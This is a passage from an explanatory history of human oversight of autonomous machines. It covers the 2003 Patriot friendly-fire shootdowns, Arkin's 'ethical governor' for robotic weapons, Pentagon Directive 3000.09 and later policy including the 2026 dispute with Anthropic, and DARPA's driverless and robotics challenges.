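- The drone may fire inside a marked area, a "kill box", once it has identified a target and has authority to release its weapons.
- People find the target beforehand, and the drone receives clearance to fire when it arrives.
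- The drone chooses and attacks targets while a person watches and can override it, which the article called "command by negation".

### The friendly-fire losses of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired after their equipment sent a radio challenge and got no reply.

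Several things that might have corrected the mistake had failed:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. A descending Tornado fitted it.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the challenge, had a fault. The likeliest cause was a loss of power that did not show up in the cockpit.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.
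- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself against missiles. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the crew had obeyed their orders. US Central Command concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

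Patriot units also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the invasion, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) puts the number of coalition flights at 41,000. These figures give two very different error rates:

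- Share of engagements that were mistakes: 2/11, or 18%
- Friendly aircraft shot down per flight: 2/41,000, or about one in 20,000

Not every flight passed a Patriot, and the second rate leaves out false alarms on which nobody fired. The comparison still helps explain why crews trusted the system so easily. A crew could watch friendly aircraft go by for weeks without seeing a mistake, then wrongly believe the computer when it reported a missile. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, even a very low error rate can mean that a high proportion of alarms are false. The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

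Hawley says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds, while the RAF's investigators say it had a minute. The investigators had the flight recorder and witness statements, so their figure is probably better, although the two sources may have timed different parts of the engagement. If the crew did have a minute, it had 120 times as long as a C-RAM operator, and lack of time cannot fully explain the shootdown.

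### Training and trust

The RAF's inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising general types of threat rather than on spotting false alarms. The US Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called the Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, joined a separate investigation in 2004. The general who requested it was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley recognised this as automation bias but mainly blamed decisions that others had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem or made sure that operators knew about it. Upgrades had also gradually turned the crew from operators into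 supervisors, but the Army had barely changed their training.

Hawley also reviewed two decades of paperwork from MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The Patriot documents mentioned neither the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 nor the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, although specialists had widely discussed both by then. Hawley's criticism is more credible because he belonged to the community he was criticising. The omission limits what defence funding can explain, because the Navy had been paying for research on supervisory control since the 1970s, yet the lessons had not reached one of the Army's most important weapons.

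The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's team wanted soldiers to make the firing decisions in practice, not just formally, and did not count "uncritical acquiescence" to the computer as effective supervision. This is close to what campaigners later called meaningful human control. The Army then tried new software and a larger command post because it thought two people in a van were no longer enough. Friendly-fire incidents were still far too common in the test, and according to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems.

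### Arkin's ethical governor

In July 2006 the Army Research Office began funding a project by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on robots that could decide for themselves to fire. One aim was to build the law of war and the rules of engagement into the robots' controls. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the project's final report, lists the contract number as W911NF-06-1-0252.

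The central component was an "ethical governor", named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give the procedure as a short program, which amounts to this rule:

Fire = R ∧ D ∧ ¬F ∧ O ∧ P

- ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
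- R is true if a person has authorised the mission and accepted responsibility, and there is a military need for force.
- D is true if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
- F is true if any prohibition applies. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement.
- O is true if at least one obligation applies. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and say what the robot must attack.
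- P is true if the robot can find a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians within a limit. The limit is higher for more important targets.

Because of O, the robot may attack a lawful target only if someone has ordered attacks on targets of that kind.

The group tested the governor on a case based on a real event of 2006, when American forces decided not to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. A simulated drone has orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside marked zones, and it finds such a group in a cemetery. The governor handles it as follows:

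1. The drone's control software proposes an attack, as it does in these simulations whenever it identifies an enemy.
2. The governor turns the sensor data and mission details into statements: the target is in the zone, it is an identified group of enemy soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark.
3. It compares these statements with the prohibitions. One of them forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark, so F is true.
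4. It blocks the attack and tells the human commander which rule was responsible.

If the same fighters had been in an open field, F would have been false and the order to attack enemy groups would have made O true. The governor would then have searched for a weapon and a firing position. Because the mission's targets were of low importance, it would have allowed very little harm to civilians.

The rule can still permit some harm. In another of the group's simulations, a convoy stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a position that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

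### Who takes responsibility

People give their approval mainly before the mission. The operator logs in with a name, a military number and the date of their last training, then picks a mission that a commander has already authorised. The software displays each obligation with news stories about similar cases, and the operator must accept the obligations one by one. It also displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility. Nobody has to approve individual shots, so the human is at best on the loop during the mission.

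The operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction:

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The robot can fire |
| Fire | No | The robot fires |
| Fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

One person can override the governor to stop a shot at once, without giving a reason. Permitting a shot that the governor has blocked requires codes from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator must also read an explanation of each rule they are about to break and tick it off. The system then logs the override and notifies higher authorities, including military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system could err only by not firing. They adapted the two-person requirement, a military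 convention, from a government and industry safety guide for unmanned systems, which they cite.

The group also gave the robot a number called "guilt", which rises when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted. As it passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. In one simulation, a bomb killed two civilians and damaged a building, although the robot had predicted no harm to either. The calculation was

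0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

on a scale where 100 disables every weapon. The 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission. The two deaths themselves add 2 points inside the brackets, the excess over the permitted civilian casualties adds 50, and the excess damage to the building adds 25. If the limit had allowed for both deaths, they would have contributed only 1.5 points to the final score. The group chose these weights arbitrarily, as Arkin and colleagues acknowledge, but they make the score depend much more on breaking the limit than on the number of people killed.

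### The dispute over the governor

The governor can apply a rule about combatants only after something else has identified the combatants. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch gave the example of a mother who runs after her children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier might understand that she is frightened, but a machine might register only people with guns and someone running towards it. Arkin's program has a line for enemies who have surrendered, but it assumes that the robot can recognise a surrender. Arkin and colleagues conceded that, in most situations, the technology of the time could not identify targets accurately enough. They expected that better sensors, faster computers and shared data would eventually make robots better at it than people.

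The Tornado case shows how serious this gap is. If a governor had received the Patriot's classification of the aircraft, D would have been true and no prohibition would have applied. An order to attack incoming missiles would have made O true, so the governor would have allowed the launch for much the same reason as the crew did.

Major Mark Martins, an Army lawyer, argued in the 1990s that the services relied too much on a "legislative" model for controlling soldiers. His *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* treated the problem as one of training. Arkin's group cites this work as evidence that badly worded rules lead to deaths, and concludes that whoever writes and translates a robot's rules carries a heavy responsibility. But the governor has only the wording to go on, while a well-trained soldier can sometimes work out what a badly worded rule means.

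Other critics asked who would answer for a robot's crimes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thought it would be unjust to blame a commander for what a fully autonomous robot did, and Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can predict a machine that learns. Arkin and colleagues replied to both that their robot would not change its rules during a mission, and that the operator would have explicitly accepted every obligation. That would make it easier to name someone responsible, but it would not show that the operator understood the rules or could have prevented a mistaken identification. An operator who ticks the same boxes before every flight may also stop reading them.

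Arkin's main reply was that critics should compare robots with real soldiers, not perfect ones. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a book that came out of the project, he proposed that robots could eventually behave more humanely than people do in war. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when a soldier might shoot out of fear. The group also used a video in which an American helicopter crew shot three men planting a bomb and was then ordered to kill the one who was wounded.

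The point about self-protection is strong. The Patriot crew fired because they thought a missile was about to hit them, and a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Commanders could have ordered an uncrewed battery to take that risk, at least if no nearby troops depended on it for protection. But human conduct is a low standard, and 66% of respondents to Arkin's own online survey wanted robots to meet a higher standard than soldiers. Comparing the two also requires error rates for soldiers and robots in similar situations, which nobody had.

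Many of the governor's benefits don't require an autonomous robot. Arkin's group suggested that the same software could warn a human operator who was about to break a rule and make them confirm the shot. A person would still have to approve each attack, and the software could catch some of their mistakes.

### What the project built

By the end of the contract in 2009, the group had working prototypes of the governor and the guilt calculation, which ran in simulation with made-up weapon data. The software that briefed operators on their responsibilities was only partly complete. In its first trial, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared. The group left it to later experiments to test whether such warnings would make real operators more likely to obey the law.

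Every rule depended on target recognition, which the group had not built. The governor was still a laboratory prototype in November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Developers of AI agents now use similar rule-based limits.

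## Pentagon policy on human judgment and autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, a few months after the Defense Science Board had recommended more autonomy. The directive sets out what the American armed services must do before they build or use a weapon that chooses its own targets. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, and it never uses the phrase "human in the loop", though many people think it requires this.

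### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's revised text, classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", so an operator can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

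Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. If an operator selects a column of tanks on a screen, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software found the column, ranked the tanks and chose when to fire. If the operator tells the weapon to attack any tank of a given model in a valley, it is autonomous.

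The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. Their operators must rely on tactics and timing to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile starts searching for a target. The operator is often out of the loop a few seconds after launch.

The table applies the directive to some invented weapons. The last column shows whether senior officials must specially approve the weapon.

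| Weapon | Category | Person's position | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank column that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | In the loop until launch | No |
| Gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a staffed base, with an operator who can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | No |
| Drone that hunts for one model of tank, with an operator who can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | Yes |
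| The same drone without a radio link | Autonomous | Out of the loop | Yes |
| Unattended device that disables vehicles' electronics without harming anyone | Autonomous | Out of the loop | No |

### Judgment without approval

The directive's best-known requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or specify when the judgment must take place, so a commander might exercise it hours before an attack, when deciding where to release a weapon and how long it will operate. The requirement can't mean a person must approve each attack, because the same document defines weapons that attack without further approval and explains how to get permission for them.

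The policy still places demands on designers. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off. The services must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must teach operators the limits of the system's autonomy. Better training on those limits might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003.

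### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two stages, before formal development and before entering service. At the first stage, the officials are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A big change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review.

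These officials consent to a type of weapon, and their approval may cover thousands of later attacks that none of them will see.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend staffed bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at objects, not people. Another covers supervised systems that protect deployed drones and robot vessels. The C-RAM gun appears to fit the first exemption. The directive sets no minimum time for an operator to intervene, so a system could count as supervised even if its operator had only half a second to do so.

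The exemption also depends on the machine's ability to tell an object from a person. In the Tornado case, the Patriot's computer classified an aircraft carrying two people as a missile.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the requirement for human judgment. According to a 2019 congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the review. That could mean that the services were not building such weapons, that they kept within the exemptions, or that any reviews were secret.

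The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines and any system that is not a weapon, so it may not cover software that only analyses intelligence, even if the output helps people choose targets. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

### The 2023 revision

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* keeps the 2012 sentence on human judgment, changing only "shall" to "will". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published the new text with notes by Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original. Scharre calls the phrase on human judgment a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have mattered a great deal.

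Most of the additions were procedural. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24. The additions included a flowchart showing which weapons need review, a working group to advise on reviews, and the department's ethical principles for AI. One of those principles calls for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on autonomous weapons, and the people it interviewed expected the changes to help developers get through the review process.

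Human Rights Watch thought the Pentagon had missed a chance to explain what "appropriate" meant. The vagueness is useful because a gun that intercepts rockets and a drone that searches a town need different kinds of supervision. But it also makes violations hard to prove, since the directive gives no figure or procedure for deciding whether a weapon leaves too little to human judgment.

### Meaningful human control

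Campaigners wanted a stricter standard. In 2013 the British group Article 36 began to call for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the phrase spread through the United Nations talks. Michael Horowitz and Scharre set out three conditions for it in 2015:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to make sure that the attack is lawful.
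3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, make their control effective.

Scharre helped write both, so the link between the Pentagon's policy and the debate over meaningful human control is documented. The influence may have run in either direction.

Human approval of each shot is neither enough to meet the standard nor always necessary. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision themselves but would probably fail the second and third conditions, given their training and their poor view of the airspace. A commander who sends a homing missile at a lone warship after careful reconnaissance might meet all three conditions without approving every shot.

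The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018. The system should respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people in charge of it, and its actions should be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Under this test, designers as well as operators can exercise control. Compliance is also harder to check, because an inspector must decide which reasons matter.

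Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the concept of meaningful human control suits military robots badly, mainly because it assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. They also note that the term has no agreed definition, and that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

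That criticism is effective against a rule requiring a person to direct every movement or approve every shot, but much weaker against Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, which mostly concern what people know and whether they have prepared properly.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues' alternative draws on mission command, a practice from the nineteenth-century Prussian army that NATO has adopted. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risks they will accept, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. With robots, a commander might ask for a safe river crossing by dawn, forbid the machines to enter a village, and let them choose their routes. The commander would still assign roles, set constraints and monitor progress.

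This is similar to the supervisory control that Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in 1967 and also modelled on a supervisor and a subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues cite later work by Sheridan, so they know at least part of that tradition.

The proposal fits how armies already work and is realistic about how little time a commander has for each machine. But mission command relies on qualities that machines may lack. The Australian military doctrine that the proposal uses calls for mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem and "disciplined initiative". Hepworth and colleagues asked whether a machine could meet such principles, and for several they answered "Yes and No".

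Accountability is also difficult. A junior officer who misreads an order can explain what happened and face a court martial, but if a robot misreads one, the commander is still responsible and may have had no way to predict the mistake. To make command meaningful, an army would probably still need something like Horowitz and Scharre's second condition, with commanders who know enough about their machines to foresee what they will do.

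### Pressure to move faster

The Pentagon became more impatient in its policy in 2026, although the directive itself did not change. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the definitions because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. By early December there was no public sign of a new version.

On 9 January 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department, which had by then started to call itself the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the memo's heading on "Responsible AI": "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Directive 3000.09 still requires weapons to follow the strategy of that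 name.

In June, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

The command did not yet exist in early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if none comes. The command's mission statement includes producing unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, which its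 leaders will have to deliver. It does not mention human judgment, but that omission proves little, since the directive would apply to the command anyway.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for defence work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

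In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers who might endanger national security. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without limits. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

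On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal label followed on 3 March. It consisted of two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
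| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A supply-chain security statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Main reasoning | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism, gave it no fair hearing and broke the statute | Hegseth stayed within his powers under the statute and the Constitution |

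Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations, although the courts disagreed about the Constitution. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the California court rejected the much wider ban on contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as continuing in mid-November.

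By 10 September, while the court proceedings were still under way, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It expected to move the rest by October.

### What each side argued

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very serious. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to prevent. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

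The Pentagon's best argument was about authority. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. An elected president and the law already set limits on the armed forces, and one can reasonably ask why a company should add its own. A commander who uses software from five suppliers might have to keep track of five sets of limits during a battle. If, as Tan says, nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is, a contract that forbids "lethal autonomous warfare" will also cause arguments about what it covers.

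The department also claimed it could no longer trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. Two of the three appeals judges took the wider worry about AI seriously. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In September the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

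The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the security argument much less convincing. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had no hidden access to the version the military used. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, and soon after it, officials were still trying to reach a contract. These facts are strong evidence that the label was partly a punishment, but they do not settle whether the Pentagon should have accepted Anthropic's terms. The court said the department could choose any supplier it liked.

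### Who can change the rule

Anthropic wanted a restriction that the Pentagon would have had to enforce on itself, so "veto" is a misleading word for it. Nobody at Anthropic would have been in or on the loop, because the company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

Accepting the promise would also have changed little at first. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If it had put Claude into an autonomous weapon, Directive 3000.09 would still have applied.

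The Pentagon can rewrite its directive or waive the senior review without asking anyone outside the government, whereas dropping Anthropic's clause would have required Anthropic's agreement. A use that violates current policy may still be lawful, so a contract for "all lawful uses" would cover it as soon as the policy changed.

The Pentagon may have refused because it wanted to keep the option of using Claude in autonomous weapons, or because it objected to any supplier setting limits. Hegseth's remark about vetoes and his order covering all AI contracts point more to the second, but the plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command mean the first can't be ruled out.

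In either case, a defence customer used its buying power against a supplier that wanted to restrict autonomous weapons. The Navy had used the same power to standardise the controls of its bomb-disposal robots. The Anthropic case shows that defence money can also discourage limits that engineers propose, at least when those limits come from outside the chain of command.

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, so the dispute was not simply between the armed forces and the technology industry. Some of those who filed may have objected to the punishment more than they supported the restriction.

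### What Congress might require

A statute would bind the Pentagon without giving a company any say. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds some detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), an autonomous weapon would need:

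- supervision by human operators
- a way for them to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough data for its controllers to monitor it
- records of how it selected its targets.

The draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses. These provisions go further than the directive, which allows weapons that nobody can override once they are active. As the Arms Control Association describes them, the provisions would legally require at least a human on the loop, but not a human in the loop. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

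Since 2012, Pentagon policy has supported a loose version of the norm, in which people design, test, approve and deploy weapons with human judgment in mind. It has never supported the strict version, in which a person approves each attack. The wording of the commitment to human judgment has survived several changes of government, but the support behind it looks weaker than it did in 2023. The directive relies on realistic testing to show that human judgment works in practice. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, while the Senate committee wants to give that office more to do.

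Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the committee's draft would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one.

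## Civilian robots, cars and learning methods, 2004 to 2026

Pentagon directives do not apply to driverless taxis or household robots. Any influence defence work had on how people supervise these machines came through engineers' careers, technical standards and published methods. DARPA's public competitions are a good place to look for that influence because their rules specified exactly what a person was allowed to do.

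### Races without drivers

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed the Mojave Desert fastest, with a limit of ten hours. DARPA's *Rules* gave the purpose as "the autonomous operation of unmanned ground combat vehicles". Congress had set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

Nobody could ride in the vehicles or drive them remotely. An early draft of the rules allowed almost no outside communication except satellite navigation signals and an emergency stop. Under that draft, teams were to build the stop themselves, but DARPA later decided to supply and operate it. This put a human on the loop, because a DARPA official could halt a vehicle, but the engineers who understood the vehicle best could not intervene.

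| Race | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 vehicles started; the best covered about 7 miles |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 started; 5 finished, 4 of them within ten hours |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 60 miles of mock city streets with traffic | 11 started; 6 finished |

Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize in 2005 in just under seven hours. DARPA staff followed each vehicle with a stop transmitter. TerraMax, a large truck, spent the night in the desert with its autonomous systems running. According to DARPA (2006), it was the first ground vehicle on record to operate autonomously for more than 24 hours. The only human help was a command to stop, a command to resume and five gallons of diesel.

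DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 event, plus the prize, but barred teams from charging their costs to government contracts. Stanford's sponsors included Volkswagen, a venture capital firm and Red Bull. DARPA paid for the course, the judges and the stop system, while private sponsors paid for much of the engineering. The prize still gave every team the same goal, and a vehicle that needed a driver could not win.

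Some of the competitors took that target into civilian work. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported that Chris Urmson, who had played key roles on Carnegie Mellon's challenge teams, had joined Google's car project. Google said it had hired some of the best engineers from the challenges, according to socalTECH's *Google Unveils Self-Driving Car Effort* (2010). These careers link DARPA's races to civilian cars, but the races had taught these engineers how to do without human control.

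Google put a person back in the driver's seat when it tested its cars on public roads. By October 2010, the cars had covered 140,000 miles with a trained operator ready to take the wheel and an engineer beside them watching the software, according to eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*. Carnegie Mellon's announcement highlighted the 1,000 miles the cars had driven with no human intervention. Each intervention counted against the machine, as in the Army's driving tests.

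### Operators on a bad link

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, held between 2012 and 2015, kept human operators in the loop. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, DARPA wanted robots that could open doors, turn valves and use tools in places too dangerous for people. It described its goal as "human-supervised" robots with "task-level autonomy", which it called the opposite of teleoperation. This was in effect supervisory control, in which an operator would tell the robot to open a door, and the robot would find the handle and work out how to move.

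DARPA discouraged teleoperation by degrading the link between operator and robot. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) describes how good and bad minutes alternated at the trials in December 2013. The link carried a million bits per second with a delay of 0.05 seconds each way in a good minute, and a tenth as much with a delay of 0.5 seconds each way in a bad one. If the operator's own delay is 0.3 seconds, the limit of stable steering under the crossover model is about 3.9 radians per second in a good minute and 1.2 in a bad one.

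The finals in June 2015 had harsher limits on communication. *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that supplied the equipment, describes two links. A permanent link for commands and basic readings carried 9,600 bits per second, less than a third of what Brooks and Sheridan had expected from sound under water. A separate, faster link carried pictures and 3D scans. Once a robot was indoors, the faster link worked only in one-second bursts, with blackouts of up to 30 seconds in between. A single burst could deliver 300 million bits, which the permanent link would have taken nearly nine hours to send.

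Robots had an hour to attempt eight tasks. Three of the 23 teams completed them all. KAIST, a South Korean university, won with a time of 44 minutes and 28 seconds. It had funded its own entry, although DARPA was funding most of the other teams that had qualified through the trials.

IWL noticed that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and inferred that these robots were more autonomous. But a German team came fourth even though it relied heavily on teleoperation to handle objects. *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018) describes an operator in a virtual-reality headset whose hand movements guided the robot's arms. The robot completed seven tasks in 34 minutes. The team had combined the slow, steady link with the fast, intermittent one, so greater autonomy was not the only way to cope with limited communications.

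Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, collected the teams' explanations of what went wrong. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. On most teams, an operator located an object such as a valve, and the robot carried out a prepared plan for that task. The software often refined the estimate of the object's position, and operators could usually correct a walking robot's footsteps.

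Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues had entered the contest thinking the robots were the problem, but came away thinking it was the operators, who were responsible for much of the good performance as well as many of the failures. They recommended research on better controls, and suggested the ideal might be a large green "go" button and an even larger red "stop" button.

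DARPA wanted robots that people with little training could operate, but the operators at its Robotics Challenge finals had practised for months. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, studied 20 of the teams and found that teams performed better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's. This is a correlation among very different robots, but it fits the Defense Science Board's advice to design the person and the machine together.

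The bad link also raised the question of what any supervised machine should do when nobody can reach it. The robot CHIMP apparently lost its connection while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues thought the robot could easily have stopped by itself.

In the later Subterranean Challenge, DARPA allowed only one person to communicate with a team of robots exploring underground. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that this rule was meant to minimise human intervention. A competition can therefore keep a human supervisor while rewarding engineers for reducing that person's work.

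### From the challenge to automatic doors

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which came second in 2015, continued this work with Navy money. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) follows the institute's robots from teleoperation in 2014 and 2015 to Alex, a humanoid that in 2026 could repeatedly go through doors automatically. The dissertation acknowledges several Office of Naval Research awards.

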